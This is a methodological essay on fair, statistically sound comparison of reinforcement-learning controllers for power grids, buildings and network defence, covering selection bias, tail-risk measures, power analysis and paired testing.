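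Agarwal and colleagues found two cases in which selection changed a published comparison. In one, an algorithm called CURL had appeared to outperform another, DER, but CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal's team scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

The paper on SUNRISE, another algorithm, tested eight settings with three runs each and reported the best setting for each game. Agarwal's team imitated this procedure with DER, varying a dummy setting that had no effect on training. Selecting the best dummy value for each game reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER. If the score from a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$, an average of three runs has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, and the best of eight such averages lies about 1.42 of these standard deviations above the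 mean, on average. The procedure therefore adds about $0.82\sigma$ to the expected score on each game even if all eight settings are equivalent.

### Runs missing from the comparison

In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) tested grid controllers in which regional agents each propose a switching action and a coordinator picks one. In the Greedy-RL version, the proposals come from simulating every action one step ahead, and only the coordinator learns. In the hardest setting, a 14-substation grid with an opponent that disconnected lines at random, training with these simulations required so much computation that only two of ten seeds finished.

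Greedy-RL's learning curves in this setting fell into two groups, one that stayed fairly low and one that climbed steeply. In the main figure, the team averaged only the high-performing seeds, because an average of both groups would have described neither. They disclosed this and plotted the individual seeds in an appendix, but an average over runs chosen for their high scores doesn't estimate how well a new run would perform.

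For each learned method, the test results below come only from the seed that did best on the validation scenarios. A full episode lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Controller | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 349.5 |
| Single PPO network | 516.8 |
| Greedy search | 622.4 |
| Greedy-RL | 923.7 |
| RL-RL (the regional agents also learn) | 1,122.4 |

Greedy-RL can produce a controller that outlasts greedy search on this grid by about 25 hours on average, but we can't conclude that it usually does. If both finished runs would survive 924 steps on the test, and the other eight would have survived only as long as the single PPO network, the ten would average 598 steps, slightly below greedy search. This case is pessimistic, since even the lower group of curves stayed above the average of the single-network controllers during training, but two finished runs are not enough to rule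 it out.

It also matters why runs are missing. The finished runs may be a fair, though tiny, sample if the others stopped only because the computing budget ran out, but they are biased towards good results if the others stopped because they were going badly.

The gap between Greedy-RL and RL-RL is also hard to interpret. If only the two finished Greedy-RL seeds were candidates for the test, the table compares the best of two runs with the best of ten. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, this gives RL-RL an average advantage of almost one standard deviation of the scores across runs.

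### Unequal tuning

De Mol and colleagues tuned every learned controller with two searches over its settings, the first of which covered up to 81 combinations on the 14-substation grid. They describe no similar search for the greedy controller, which might have been more competitive if it had looked more than one step ahead. If Lehna and colleagues had compared their learned agent only with the original rule-based agent, it would have led by more than 10 points, but it tied with the improved version.

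A good algorithm can score badly if its settings are chosen carelessly. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, PPO averaged 2,201 on the cheetah task when the network that chooses actions had two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Scores also depend on the code. Three implementations of TRPO with the same size of network averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task, so a new algorithm that scored 1,000 would have beaten two of them and lost to the third.

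Sometimes the missing baseline is as simple as random choice. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning for computer security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) retrained a controller that alters reports of a malicious program's behaviour so that a detector misses it. They compared it with choosing permitted alterations at random. Random choice did well, so much of the controller's success came from the list of permitted alterations rather than from what it had learned.

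The length of training can also favour one method over another. McFadden and colleagues trained a network defender using four configurations of PPO, with 20 runs each. After 2.5 million steps, two configurations had roughly levelled off while the other two were still improving, so stopping earlier or later might have changed their ranking.

### How common these faults are

McFadden and colleagues also checked 66 security papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological faults. Each paper had appeared at a highly ranked conference or journal, or had gathered more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers assessed every paper independently and agreed on 81.5% of the verdicts. They settled the rest by discussion, and chose the milder verdict if the evidence was ambiguous. These are the counts for the five faults that bear most directly on rankings:

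| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of variation across training runs | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| No evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| No proof that gains came from learning | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| No case for reinforcement learning over other methods | 8 | 21 | 37 |

Counting partial faults, the papers averaged 5.8 of the 11, and every paper had at least two. A paper with these faults may still have reached the right conclusion, but readers have less reason to trust it. The review did not count how many papers reported only their best run or chose checkpoints on the test data. The sample covers security in general, with only seven papers on automated network defence and four on cyber-physical systems, so the percentages may not hold for research on grids or water networks.

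### Differences that survive small samples

Some differences are too large for chance to explain, even with five runs. Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms on four simulated robots, with five runs of each, which makes 24 pairwise comparisons. In six of these, every run of one algorithm beat every run of the other. If two algorithms are equally good, the probability of this happening is $2/\binom{10}{5}$, or 0.8%, whatever the distribution of scores, so chance alone would produce about 0.2 such cases in 24 comparisons. With three runs of each algorithm, the probability would be 10%.

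The cheetah task is one of the six cases. The algorithm deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) averaged 5,037 (95% interval 3,664 to 6,574), while TRPO averaged about 1,255 (95% interval 999 to 1,464). Five runs are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they leave little doubt that DDPG scores higher on this task. A reader can recognise such a case when the researchers publish every run, the two sets of scores do not overlap, and the gap is large compared with the spread within each set.

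Beating every rival run is much weaker evidence of a better algorithm when a team reports only its best runs. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and a team trains ten controllers with its own algorithm but compares only the best five with five runs of the rival. All five will beat every rival run 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% if the team had trained only five.

A clear gap between two algorithms' runs could also come from unequal tuning or differences in code. In separate experiments with matching network sizes, the original TRPO code averaged 1,939 on the cheetah task and one implementation of DDPG averaged 1,573. A researcher who compared those two programs would have found no advantage for DDPG.

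## Measures of spread and of bad outcomes

When a paper reports the score of every training run, readers can see whether any run failed. Most papers instead report one or two summary numbers, and some of the most popular summary numbers stay the same however badly the worst runs do.

### Seven summaries of the same 20 runs

Suppose a team trains 20 grid controllers with one algorithm and scores each by the percentage of test time for which it keeps the grid running. In order, these invented scores are:

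5, 8, 11, 74, 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 82, 83, 84, 85, 86, 87, 88, 90

Three of the controllers failed, and the other 17 work reasonably well.

| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.8 | What do the runs average? |
| Median | 80.5 | What score do half the runs beat? |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 80.6 | What does the middle half of the runs average? |
| Standard deviation | 27.4 | How far do runs typically lie from the mean? |
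| Standard error | 6.1 | How far is this mean likely to be from the algorithm's true mean? |
| 5th-to-95th-percentile range | 83 | How wide is the band that holds the middle 90% of runs? |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 10% | 6.5 | What does the worst tenth of runs average? |

The team calculates the IQM by dropping the five lowest and five highest scores, which removes all three failures, and averaging the other ten. If those three controllers had scored 73 instead, the median and the IQM would be the same, while the mean would rise to about 80.6. The IQM starts to fall only when more than a quarter of the runs fail.

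The failures do lower the mean, but a reader who sees only 70.8 can't tell that anything failed.

CVaR is the average of the worst cases. If $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest of $n$ scores, $x_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, the CVaR for the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n,$$

when $\alpha n$ is a whole number. Here the worst 10% is two runs, which average 6.5. The choice of fraction matters. The worst 25% averages 34.8, because it mixes the three failures with two working controllers.

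The standard error is the only one of the seven that shrinks towards zero as the team trains more controllers. If the team trained 2,000 and got the same mix of scores, the standard error would drop from 6.1 to 0.6, the standard deviation would barely change (26.7), and the percentile range and CVaR would stay at 83 and 6.5. Error bars of ±0.6 on a graph could easily make the algorithm look very consistent, even though 300 of the 2,000 controllers (15%) would fail.

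### Percentile ranges and learning curves

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the 5th-to-95th-percentile range because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they divide it by the range of possible scores and call the result the min-max IPR-90 (IPR stands for inter-percentile range):

$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{x^{(95)} - x^{(5)}}{M - m} \times 100\%,$$

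where $x^{(95)}$ and $x^{(5)}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the run scores, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest scores the task allows. For the 20 invented runs, the percentiles are 88 and 5, so the result is 83%. (Software that interpolates between scores gives about 80%.) As a rule of thumb, Tanaka and Mahmood treat 5% as a reasonable level, since that was the largest value among their image classifiers.

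The choice of denominator needs care in infrastructure work. On the L2RPN scale, which runs from −100 to 100, an 83-point range would count as only 41.5%. Network-defence scores often have no fixed lower limit. For tasks without known limits, Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest scores from their own experiments, so one disastrous run of one algorithm can widen the denominator and lower the figure for all the others.

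A low IPR-90 doesn't necessarily mean that the controllers perform well, because 20 controllers that all failed with scores around 5 would have an IPR-90 close to zero. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore also report the median and leave out of the average any tasks that an algorithm could not learn. Failures in fewer than 5% of runs, such as one controller in 40, don't affect the IPR-90 because they fall outside the middle 90% of scores.

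Their second proposal concerns learning curves, which show how scores change during training. The usual graph shows the mean across runs at each moment, with a shaded band around it. If some runs succeed and others fail, the mean curve falls between them and matches no actual run. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run's curve faintly and highlight the curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of overall performance. In one of their graphs, the 5th-percentile curve shows a TD-MPC2 run failing to balance a pole on a cart, a failure that the standard-error band did not show.

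### What five or ten runs can miss

Extreme percentiles are hard to estimate from a few runs. If the team had trained only five of the 20 invented controllers, chosen at random, it would have had a 40% chance of getting no failures. With no failures, the range would have been at most 16 points instead of 83. The next table shows the general problem for any continuous distribution of scores.

| Runs | Chance that even the worst run beats the true 5th percentile | Confidence that the lowest-to-highest range covers at least 90% of possible runs |
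|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 61% |
| 50 | 8% | 97% |

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a deep Q-network on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of training runs did very badly, but a sample of ten runs included none of them, so the sample average was too high and four of the confidence intervals calculated from it missed the true mean. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation in this case, but that is optimistic as a general rule, because at a 5% failure rate more than a third of 20-run samples contain no failures.

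They recommend tolerance intervals, which allow for this uncertainty. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of all the runs an algorithm might produce, with a stated level of confidence. To calculate one, a researcher takes the range between two sample percentiles and widens it by an amount that depends on the number of runs. As the number of runs grows, the widening disappears and the interval approaches the true percentile range, whereas a confidence interval for the mean would shrink to a point.

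An interval taken directly from the scores can widen only as far as the lowest and highest scores. A team needs at least 46 runs to claim with 95% confidence that this interval covers 90% of possible runs, and at least 14 to claim that it covers 70%, according to the formula behind the last column of the table. A team with five runs can't make either claim without assuming a shape for the distribution of scores.

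Even with five runs, the percentile range reflects the observed scores better than a standard deviation does, as Tanaka and Mahmood argue. They also consider tolerance intervals needlessly complicated for describing variation, but a utility about to pay for a new training run has to allow for failures that the sample missed, and the percentile range describes only the observed scores.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to plot the whole distribution as a performance profile. For each threshold $\tau$, the profile shows the fraction of runs that score above it:

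$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_n > \tau].$$

For the invented runs, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 85% by a score of 11 and stays flat until 74, so the failures are obvious. A reader can also find the median, where the curve crosses 50%, and the share of runs that meet any chosen requirement. Tanaka and Mahmood object that they would have had to inspect more than 100 curves, one for each combination of algorithm and task, but a utility comparing three algorithms on its own grid would have only three curves to inspect.

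Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 80, the invented runs have a gap of 11.6 points, and the three failures account for 10.8 of those points. This measure suits infrastructure well if the target is a real service requirement.

### Reliability during and after training

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed separate measures of variation during training, between runs, and between trials of a finished controller. For each, they measure dispersion with the interquartile range (IQR), which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with CVaR.

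| Source of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time, within one training run | IQR of the changes between successive checks, in a moving window | CVaR of those changes (short-term) and of the drop from the best score so far (long-term) |
| Separate training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR of the final scores |
| Repeated trials of one fixed controller | IQR across trials | CVaR across trials |

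Dispersion over time measures the spread of changes in score, not of the scores themselves, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. Short-term and long-term risk can differ greatly. A controller that loses two points at each of ten successive checks has a worst short-term drop of only two points, but a long-term drop of 20.

Like the IQM, the IQR can hide failures. It is only 8 points for the 20 invented runs because the failures lie outside the middle half. Anyone who reports Chan and colleagues' dispersion across runs without the matching risk measure can therefore miss every failure.

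Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms for simulated robots, with 30 runs on each task. SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, had the best median performance, at about the same level. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but the finished controllers from both were relatively unreliable from trial to trial. On Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Reliability therefore needs to be measured separately from median performance.

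A company about to train a new controller needs to know the risk across runs, while one that has already chosen a controller needs to know the risk across trials. Pooling all the results gives neither figure. If the team tested its 20 hypothetical controllers on 100 weeks each, the three failed ones would supply 300 of the 2,000 results. The worst 10% of the pool would then come almost entirely from failed controllers and show little or nothing about the good controllers' bad weeks.

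### Reward design in network defence

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied several of these measures to controllers that defend simulated computer networks. Such simulators usually use dense rewards, which give frequent feedback by scoring many events and actions. The team compared these with sparse rewards, which are zero except in a few important situations.

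The controllers can't be compared by total reward, because each is scored under different rules. Total reward can also fail to reflect successful attacks. These simulators process the attacker's and the defender's moves in turn and then calculate the reward. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step, and used the higher number.

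They trained 25 controllers for each reward and setting, mostly with PPO, and tested the final controllers over 1,000 episodes. They set up Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, with chains of 2 to 50 machines. MiniCAGE is a faster version of the 13-machine company network from the second CAGE Challenge. The next table shows the PPO controllers' average number of compromised machines per step, overall and in the worst 5% of results. The Yawning Titan results are averages over five network sizes and three rules for who moves first, with decoys available to the defender. The last column shows how often per episode the attacker disrupted the operational server, its final target.

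| Reward | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, server disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: bonus for a clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse: bonus and penalty | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse: penalty for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Dense: penalty per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
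| Dense: many penalties, some for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

In MiniCAGE, the bonus also requires the attacker to be confined to the part of the network with users' machines, and the penalty applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server.

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards with a bonus gave clearly better results on both the mean and the worst 5%. On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, all 50 runs with these rewards reached the best possible score of 0.90, and none of the 50 runs with dense rewards did. The reward with only a penalty gave poor results. Bates and colleagues explain that the penalty becomes rarer as a controller improves, so the controller has less to learn from.

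In MiniCAGE, the ranking of the rewards depends on the measure. The sparse bonus had the best mean, but its worst 5% was about 50% worse than the standard dense reward's, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues still prefer the sparse bonus because it kept the attacker mostly on users' machines, while controllers trained with the dense reward often let the attacker control more important ones. They suggest that further tuning might reduce the disruptions. But if the server runs a physical plant, its owner could reasonably prefer the dense reward. The study's general conclusion that sparse rewards give lower-risk controllers doesn't hold for this network.

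The team also rescored the MiniCAGE controllers with the competition's reward. Controllers trained with the sparse bonus had a worse mean score than those trained with the dense reward (−1.37 against −0.99 per step) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). The rare, heavily penalised disruptions pulled down the mean but hardly affected the median.

The results for reliability during training are harder to interpret. In Yawning Titan, dispersion over time was more than 20 times as large for the dense rewards as for the sparse ones. Unless the team rescaled the curves first, some of that gap could come from the difference in scale, since dense rewards reached about −1,000 per episode and sparse ones stayed between −100 and 100. The penalty-only reward also had very low dispersion, because its controllers were consistently poor.

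To measure dispersion across runs, Bates and colleagues subtract a mean $\mu$ from each run's reward, divide by $\sigma$ and take the IQR. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those same runs, the result doesn't measure the size of the spread, because doubling every difference between runs leaves it unchanged. Failed runs can even lower it, which would wrongly suggest more consistency. In the invented set, it would be about 1.6 for the 17 working controllers and 0.3 with the three failures included. The number of runs that reach a stated standard, which the team also reports, is a better guide to consistency.

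### When the interquartile mean is useful

Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons for recommending the IQM. When researchers compare algorithms across dozens of video games and can do only a few runs of each, one game can dominate the mean. Two of the algorithms in their study scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. The median, by contrast, might not change even if an algorithm scored zero on almost half the games. The IQM averages the middle half of all the scores, so extreme ones have little effect on it. Its confidence intervals are also much narrower than the median's, so researchers need fewer runs to detect a real improvement. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing performance profiles and every individual score alongside it.

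Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for comparisons across many tasks, some trivial and some nearly impossible, but warn against using it to justify fewer runs. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of the deep Q-network in nearly every environment they tested. In one environment, a few controllers learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. Dropping those runs as outliers would leave the algorithm's most important fault out of the results.

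Even across many tasks, the IQM can be a poor choice for infrastructure. Agarwal and colleagues' version pools the scores from all tasks before dropping the top and bottom quarters, so the bottom quarter may come largely from the hardest tasks. An IQM over all the RL2Grid tasks would probably leave out scores like PPO's 4% survival on the 118-substation grid with maintenance and attacks, even though such tasks most resemble running a real grid.

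Researchers who want to know which of two algorithms usually learns better can reasonably report the interquartile mean (IQM) over many tasks. A grid operator has one grid and has to deal with every failure on it, so the mean, the number of failed runs and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) are more useful to the operator. With 20 runs, a researcher can also plot each score as a dot, which takes no more space than an error bar.

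### Violations and outages beside the reward

A reward usually combines several goals, so very different behaviour can earn the same total. Suppose a pump controller gets one point for each percent of energy it saves and loses five points for each hour of low water pressure. It would score 7 by saving 12% with one hour of low pressure, or by saving 7% with none. Customers would notice the hour of low pressure, but the total doesn't show it, so developers should report hours of low pressure, overloaded lines or undelivered electricity separately, in physical units.

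An average of these quantities can still hide serious events. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a controller with a safety budget of 25 cost points per episode. If it incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 points in each of the other ten, its average is 10, well within the budget, but its worst tenth averages four times the budget. (For costs, CVaR averages the highest values instead of the lowest.)

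They tested five standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning on simulated navigation tasks. In every combination of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean alone would have been enough to reject them. The exception was CPO on one task, where the cost averaged 19 across all episodes but 139 in the worst tenth. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained controllers, about one in ten, met the budget on average but exceeded it in CVaR. Most combinations of method and task had no such cases.

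Reports should also give the reward alongside safety figures, because a controller can avoid violations by doing very little. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the safety constraints on one navigation task, the controllers earned almost no reward, and their worst episodes still exceeded the safety budget. On two simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget and kept the reward high.

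*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost of load shedding, which means cutting off some customers' supply to keep a network running. The calculation covers combinations of solar output and demand, each weighted by its probability. In this paper $\alpha$ is a confidence level, so 0.95 refers to the worst 5%, while Tetteh and Fleming's 0.1 refers to the worst 10%.

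CVaR is still an average, so ten one-hour blackouts can give the same figure as one ten-hour blackout. Developers should therefore also describe the worst scenario, including the week, the fault and what the controller did, so that engineers can replay it and look for the cause. The worst result tends to get worse as the number of scenarios grows, so two controllers' worst results can be compared fairly only if both faced the same scenarios.

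## Designing and reporting a comparison of controllers

To compare controllers fairly, a team has to decide before it sees any test results what it wants to claim, which conditions the claim covers, how many controllers to train and how to tune each method. It can then run the final test once, on scenarios it did not use to make those decisions.

### The claim and the scenarios

A team comparing a new training algorithm for grid controllers with PPO needs a more specific claim than "the new algorithm is better". The team could test whether controllers trained with the new algorithm survive longer, on average, than PPO controllers in winter weeks on one named network, with outages at their recorded rates. The team should also write down the smallest improvement that would matter to an operator, say 4 percentage points of survival time, because the number of training runs needed depends on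 it.

The scenario population is the full set of conditions that the claim covers. A rule such as "every week from November to March since 2015, with outages at recorded rates" lets another team draw new scenarios from the same population. A published test can cover a narrower population than it appears to. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of five power-system tasks, trains transmission controllers on British demand from April to December 2025 and tests them on days from January to March 2026. The test days all come from one winter, so the scores are weak evidence about other winters. The benchmark labels this test "in-distribution", although the training period contains no day from January to March.

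### How many training runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to use power analysis to choose the number of runs. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none.

If both algorithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs and the team trains $n$ controllers with each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which gives

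$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63. These figures use the normal approximation. Welch's test accounts for the uncertainty in the measured standard deviations and needs about one more run per algorithm in each case.

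In the earlier invented example, with 8 points of variation between runs, the team would need 63 runs of each algorithm to detect a 4-point improvement, assuming it measures each controller's average almost exactly. If it tests the controllers on 50 shared weeks, it needs about 65 runs of each algorithm, and if it tests them on only ten, it needs about 74. Distinguishing an algorithm that fails in 10% of runs from one that fails in 30% also takes about 60 runs of each.

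The calculation needs an estimate of $\sigma$, which usually comes from a pilot study. Colas and colleagues began with five runs each of two versions of DDPG on the simulated cheetah. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference was as large as the measured one, the chance of missing it was 51% with five runs of each and 19% with ten. They trained ten of each, and the difference was significant. These percentages assume the researchers know in advance which version should win. Without that assumption, about 13 runs of each are needed, based on the same pilot figures.

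Colas and colleagues show that a five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which would lead a team to plan seven runs when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes. When the expected difference is large, a pilot that size takes more runs than the main experiment, so a team might reasonably start from the published standard deviation of a similar algorithm and round up.

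Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much more precise average scores become with additional training runs on *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots with safety limits. They trained eight algorithms 20 times each on eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average scores. The typical half-width was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, and they used ten runs for their main results.

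Much of the early narrowing comes from the formula for the interval, so it happens whatever the task. The half-width of a standard 95% interval is 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The interval narrows more slowly after five runs, but that doesn't mean five are enough. If two algorithms each have an interval of ±22% of the mean, a difference between them of less than about a quarter of the mean could still be due to chance.

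On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% after 20 runs, because an occasional run learned nothing useful. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree. A team that stops adding runs when its interval looks narrow enough can therefore stop much too early.

Stopping at the first significant result causes a similar problem. If a team tests for a difference after 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs and stops as soon as it finds one, two identical algorithms will seem to differ about 13% of the time instead of 5%. The team should fix the number of runs in advance.

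### When that many runs cost too much

Researchers who work with large simulators may not have enough computing time for 63 runs, or even 16. According to Pan and colleagues, training and evaluating the baselines for the MARL2Grid-TR benchmark took roughly 120,000 hours of processor time.

Faster simulators can sometimes make many training runs practical. PowerZooJax runs the power-flow calculations and the training on a graphics processor. A transmission run of 20 million steps takes 515 seconds on one workstation, so 63 runs of each of two algorithms would take about 18 hours. With the team's conventional simulator, each run takes about three hours, and the comparison would take 16 days. However, the controller in the fast version commits and dispatches generators over a single day and does not reroute power, and Pan and colleagues warn that the benchmark is not a deployment-ready simulator.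 A team could use such a simulator to screen ideas and estimate the spread between runs, then confirm the most promising result on a more detailed one.

A narrower claim also takes less computing to test. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to choose questions they have enough computing to answer. Instead of ranking six algorithms, a team can test one change to one algorithm, or compare two trained controllers without claiming that the result would hold if they were retrained.

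If the budget still allows only five runs of each algorithm, the team can report the interval and state that the results don't show which algorithm is better. With 8 points of variation between runs, a measured lead of 4 points for the new algorithm would have an interval from about −8 to 16. A 10-point disadvantage would then be unlikely, which may be enough to justify more work on the new algorithm.

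### Tuning, baselines and the final freeze

Every method should get the same tuning budget. Patterson and colleagues suggest measuring the budget by the number of combinations of settings tested, so if a method with one adjustable setting gets six values, a method with two gets a three-by-two grid. They also recommend testing a wider range if the best value lies at the edge of the original one.

Changing a setting that several methods share can change how they rank against other methods. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's limit on the size of each update from 0.3 to 0.1 on a block-pushing task, the rewards of three PPO-based methods rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three methods overtook FOCOPS, a competitor that had been ahead.

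The controllers being compared also need the same information. *One Agent per Zone* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis et al., 2026) compares ways of heating and cooling a simulated three-storey office. Its proposed controller uses active inference, in which an agent for each of 15 zones learns a probabilistic model of its zone and plans two hours ahead. Each agent also reads electricity meters on the other floors. The competitors included neural networks trained with MADDPG, a multi-agent reinforcement-learning algorithm. Annual peak demand averaged 88.3 kW with active inference and 106.0 kW with MADDPG without the floor meter readings. A version of MADDPG with the readings averaged 97.0 kW, so access to the meters may account for about half of the original gap.

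A comparison should test conventional controllers as carefully as learned ones. Kasnesis and colleagues included three rule-based controllers and ran the main one with a range of cooling margins, so that a single poor setting would not understate how well it could perform. One rule-based controller had the lowest cost of all the controllers in the study, including the learned ones, and another provided the most comfort.

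A comparison should also include a do-nothing baseline, which shows how hard the scenarios are. A controller that keeps the grid running 97% of the time is unimpressive if the grid survives 95% of the time without it. Patterson and colleagues suggest adding a random controller and an "oracle" with information no real controller could have, such as a perfect forecast. The oracle's performance shows roughly how much room for improvement remains.

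When tuning ends, the team freezes the settings, the checkpoint rule, the measure and the analysis. It then trains new controllers with new training seeds and tests them on held-out scenarios, because part of the winning setting's tuning score was probably luck. If the team tried each setting with only a few runs, it may still have picked the wrong one, and even a hundred fresh runs would not correct that choice. Patterson and colleagues propose resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing a winner each time, which shows how much the tuned score depends on luck in the selection.

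### Pairing by scenario

Testing all controllers on the same scenarios makes a comparison much more precise when some scenarios are far harder than others. In this invented example, two controllers are tested on the same six weeks, and each score is the percentage of a week that the controller survived.

| Week | Controller A | Controller B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 91 | 4 |
| 2 | 88 | 85 | 3 |
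| 3 | 81 | 76 | 5 |
| 4 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| 6 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Mean | 66.7 | 62.7 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 25.9 | 26.1 | 1.8 |

An unpaired analysis compares two sets of scores, each with a standard deviation of about 26 points, and gives a 95% interval of −29 to 37 for the difference. The paired analysis uses only the differences in the last column. Their mean has a standard error of $1.8/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.73, and the 95% interval is 2.1 to 5.9.

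Kasnesis and colleagues used this design for their office. They trained or adapted the learned controllers on one standard New York weather year, then switched learning off. They tested on five new years, made by adding random variation to the temperature and humidity, and confirmed from the logs that every controller had the same weather. The table shows the average result for active inference minus that for each competitor, and the number of years in which active inference did better. The "proactive" rules, unlike the "reactive" ones, heat or cool the building before people arrive.

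| Measure | Minus reactive rules | Minus proactive rules | Minus MADDPG with meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual peak (kW) | −5.5 (5 of 5) | −2.6 (3 of 5) | −8.7 (5 of 5) |
| Energy (MWh) | +11.2 (0 of 5) | −21.8 (5 of 5) | −2.1 (5 of 5) |
| Cost (thousand dollars) | +1.6 (0 of 5) | −5.7 (5 of 5) | −0.5 (5 of 5) |
| Comfort score (maximum 1) | −0.004 (0 of 5) | −0.034 (0 of 5) | −0.015 (0 of 5) |

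Active inference cost an average of \$55,400 and MADDPG with meters \$55,900, each with a standard deviation of about \$1,100 between years. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.5, but a paired comparison shows that active inference was cheaper in all five years. Five years is still a very small sample, because if neither controller had an advantage, one of them would be cheaper in all five 6% of the time.

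Testing on several years also reversed one result. In the standard weather year, the proactive rules with the widest cooling margin had a peak of 82.8 kW, lower than active inference at 84.7 kW. Over the five altered years, the peak averaged 92.8 kW for the same rules and 88.3 kW for active inference. An annual peak depends on a single 15-minute interval, so chance on one day can change it. Kasnesis and colleagues do not claim that active inference reliably lowers peak demand compared with the proactive rules at their standard setting, because it had the lower peak in only three of the five years.

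The team trained each MADDPG version only once, so the results concern those particular controllers. The test years all use the same building and occupancy, and their weather consists of variations on a single year.

Pairing does not cancel the interaction between controller and scenario or the randomness in the controllers' actions. In the invented example, the interaction makes controller A's advantage range from 2 to 7 points. Action sampling causes most of the variation for the network defender KEEP, so pairing would reduce the standard error of a difference by only about 6%.

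The same environment seed doesn't guarantee the same scenario. Patterson and colleagues describe a program that uses one random-number generator for everything. A larger neural network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so the simulator begins from a different state. Using separate generators for the controller and the environment fixes this. Faults can still differ if they depend on what the controller does, as with the L2RPN opponent that cancels some attacks when a line is already out of service.

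Some researchers also pair training runs by giving both algorithms the same training seed. This helps only if runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that shared starting weights and first experience, so pairing by seed is unlikely to help much.

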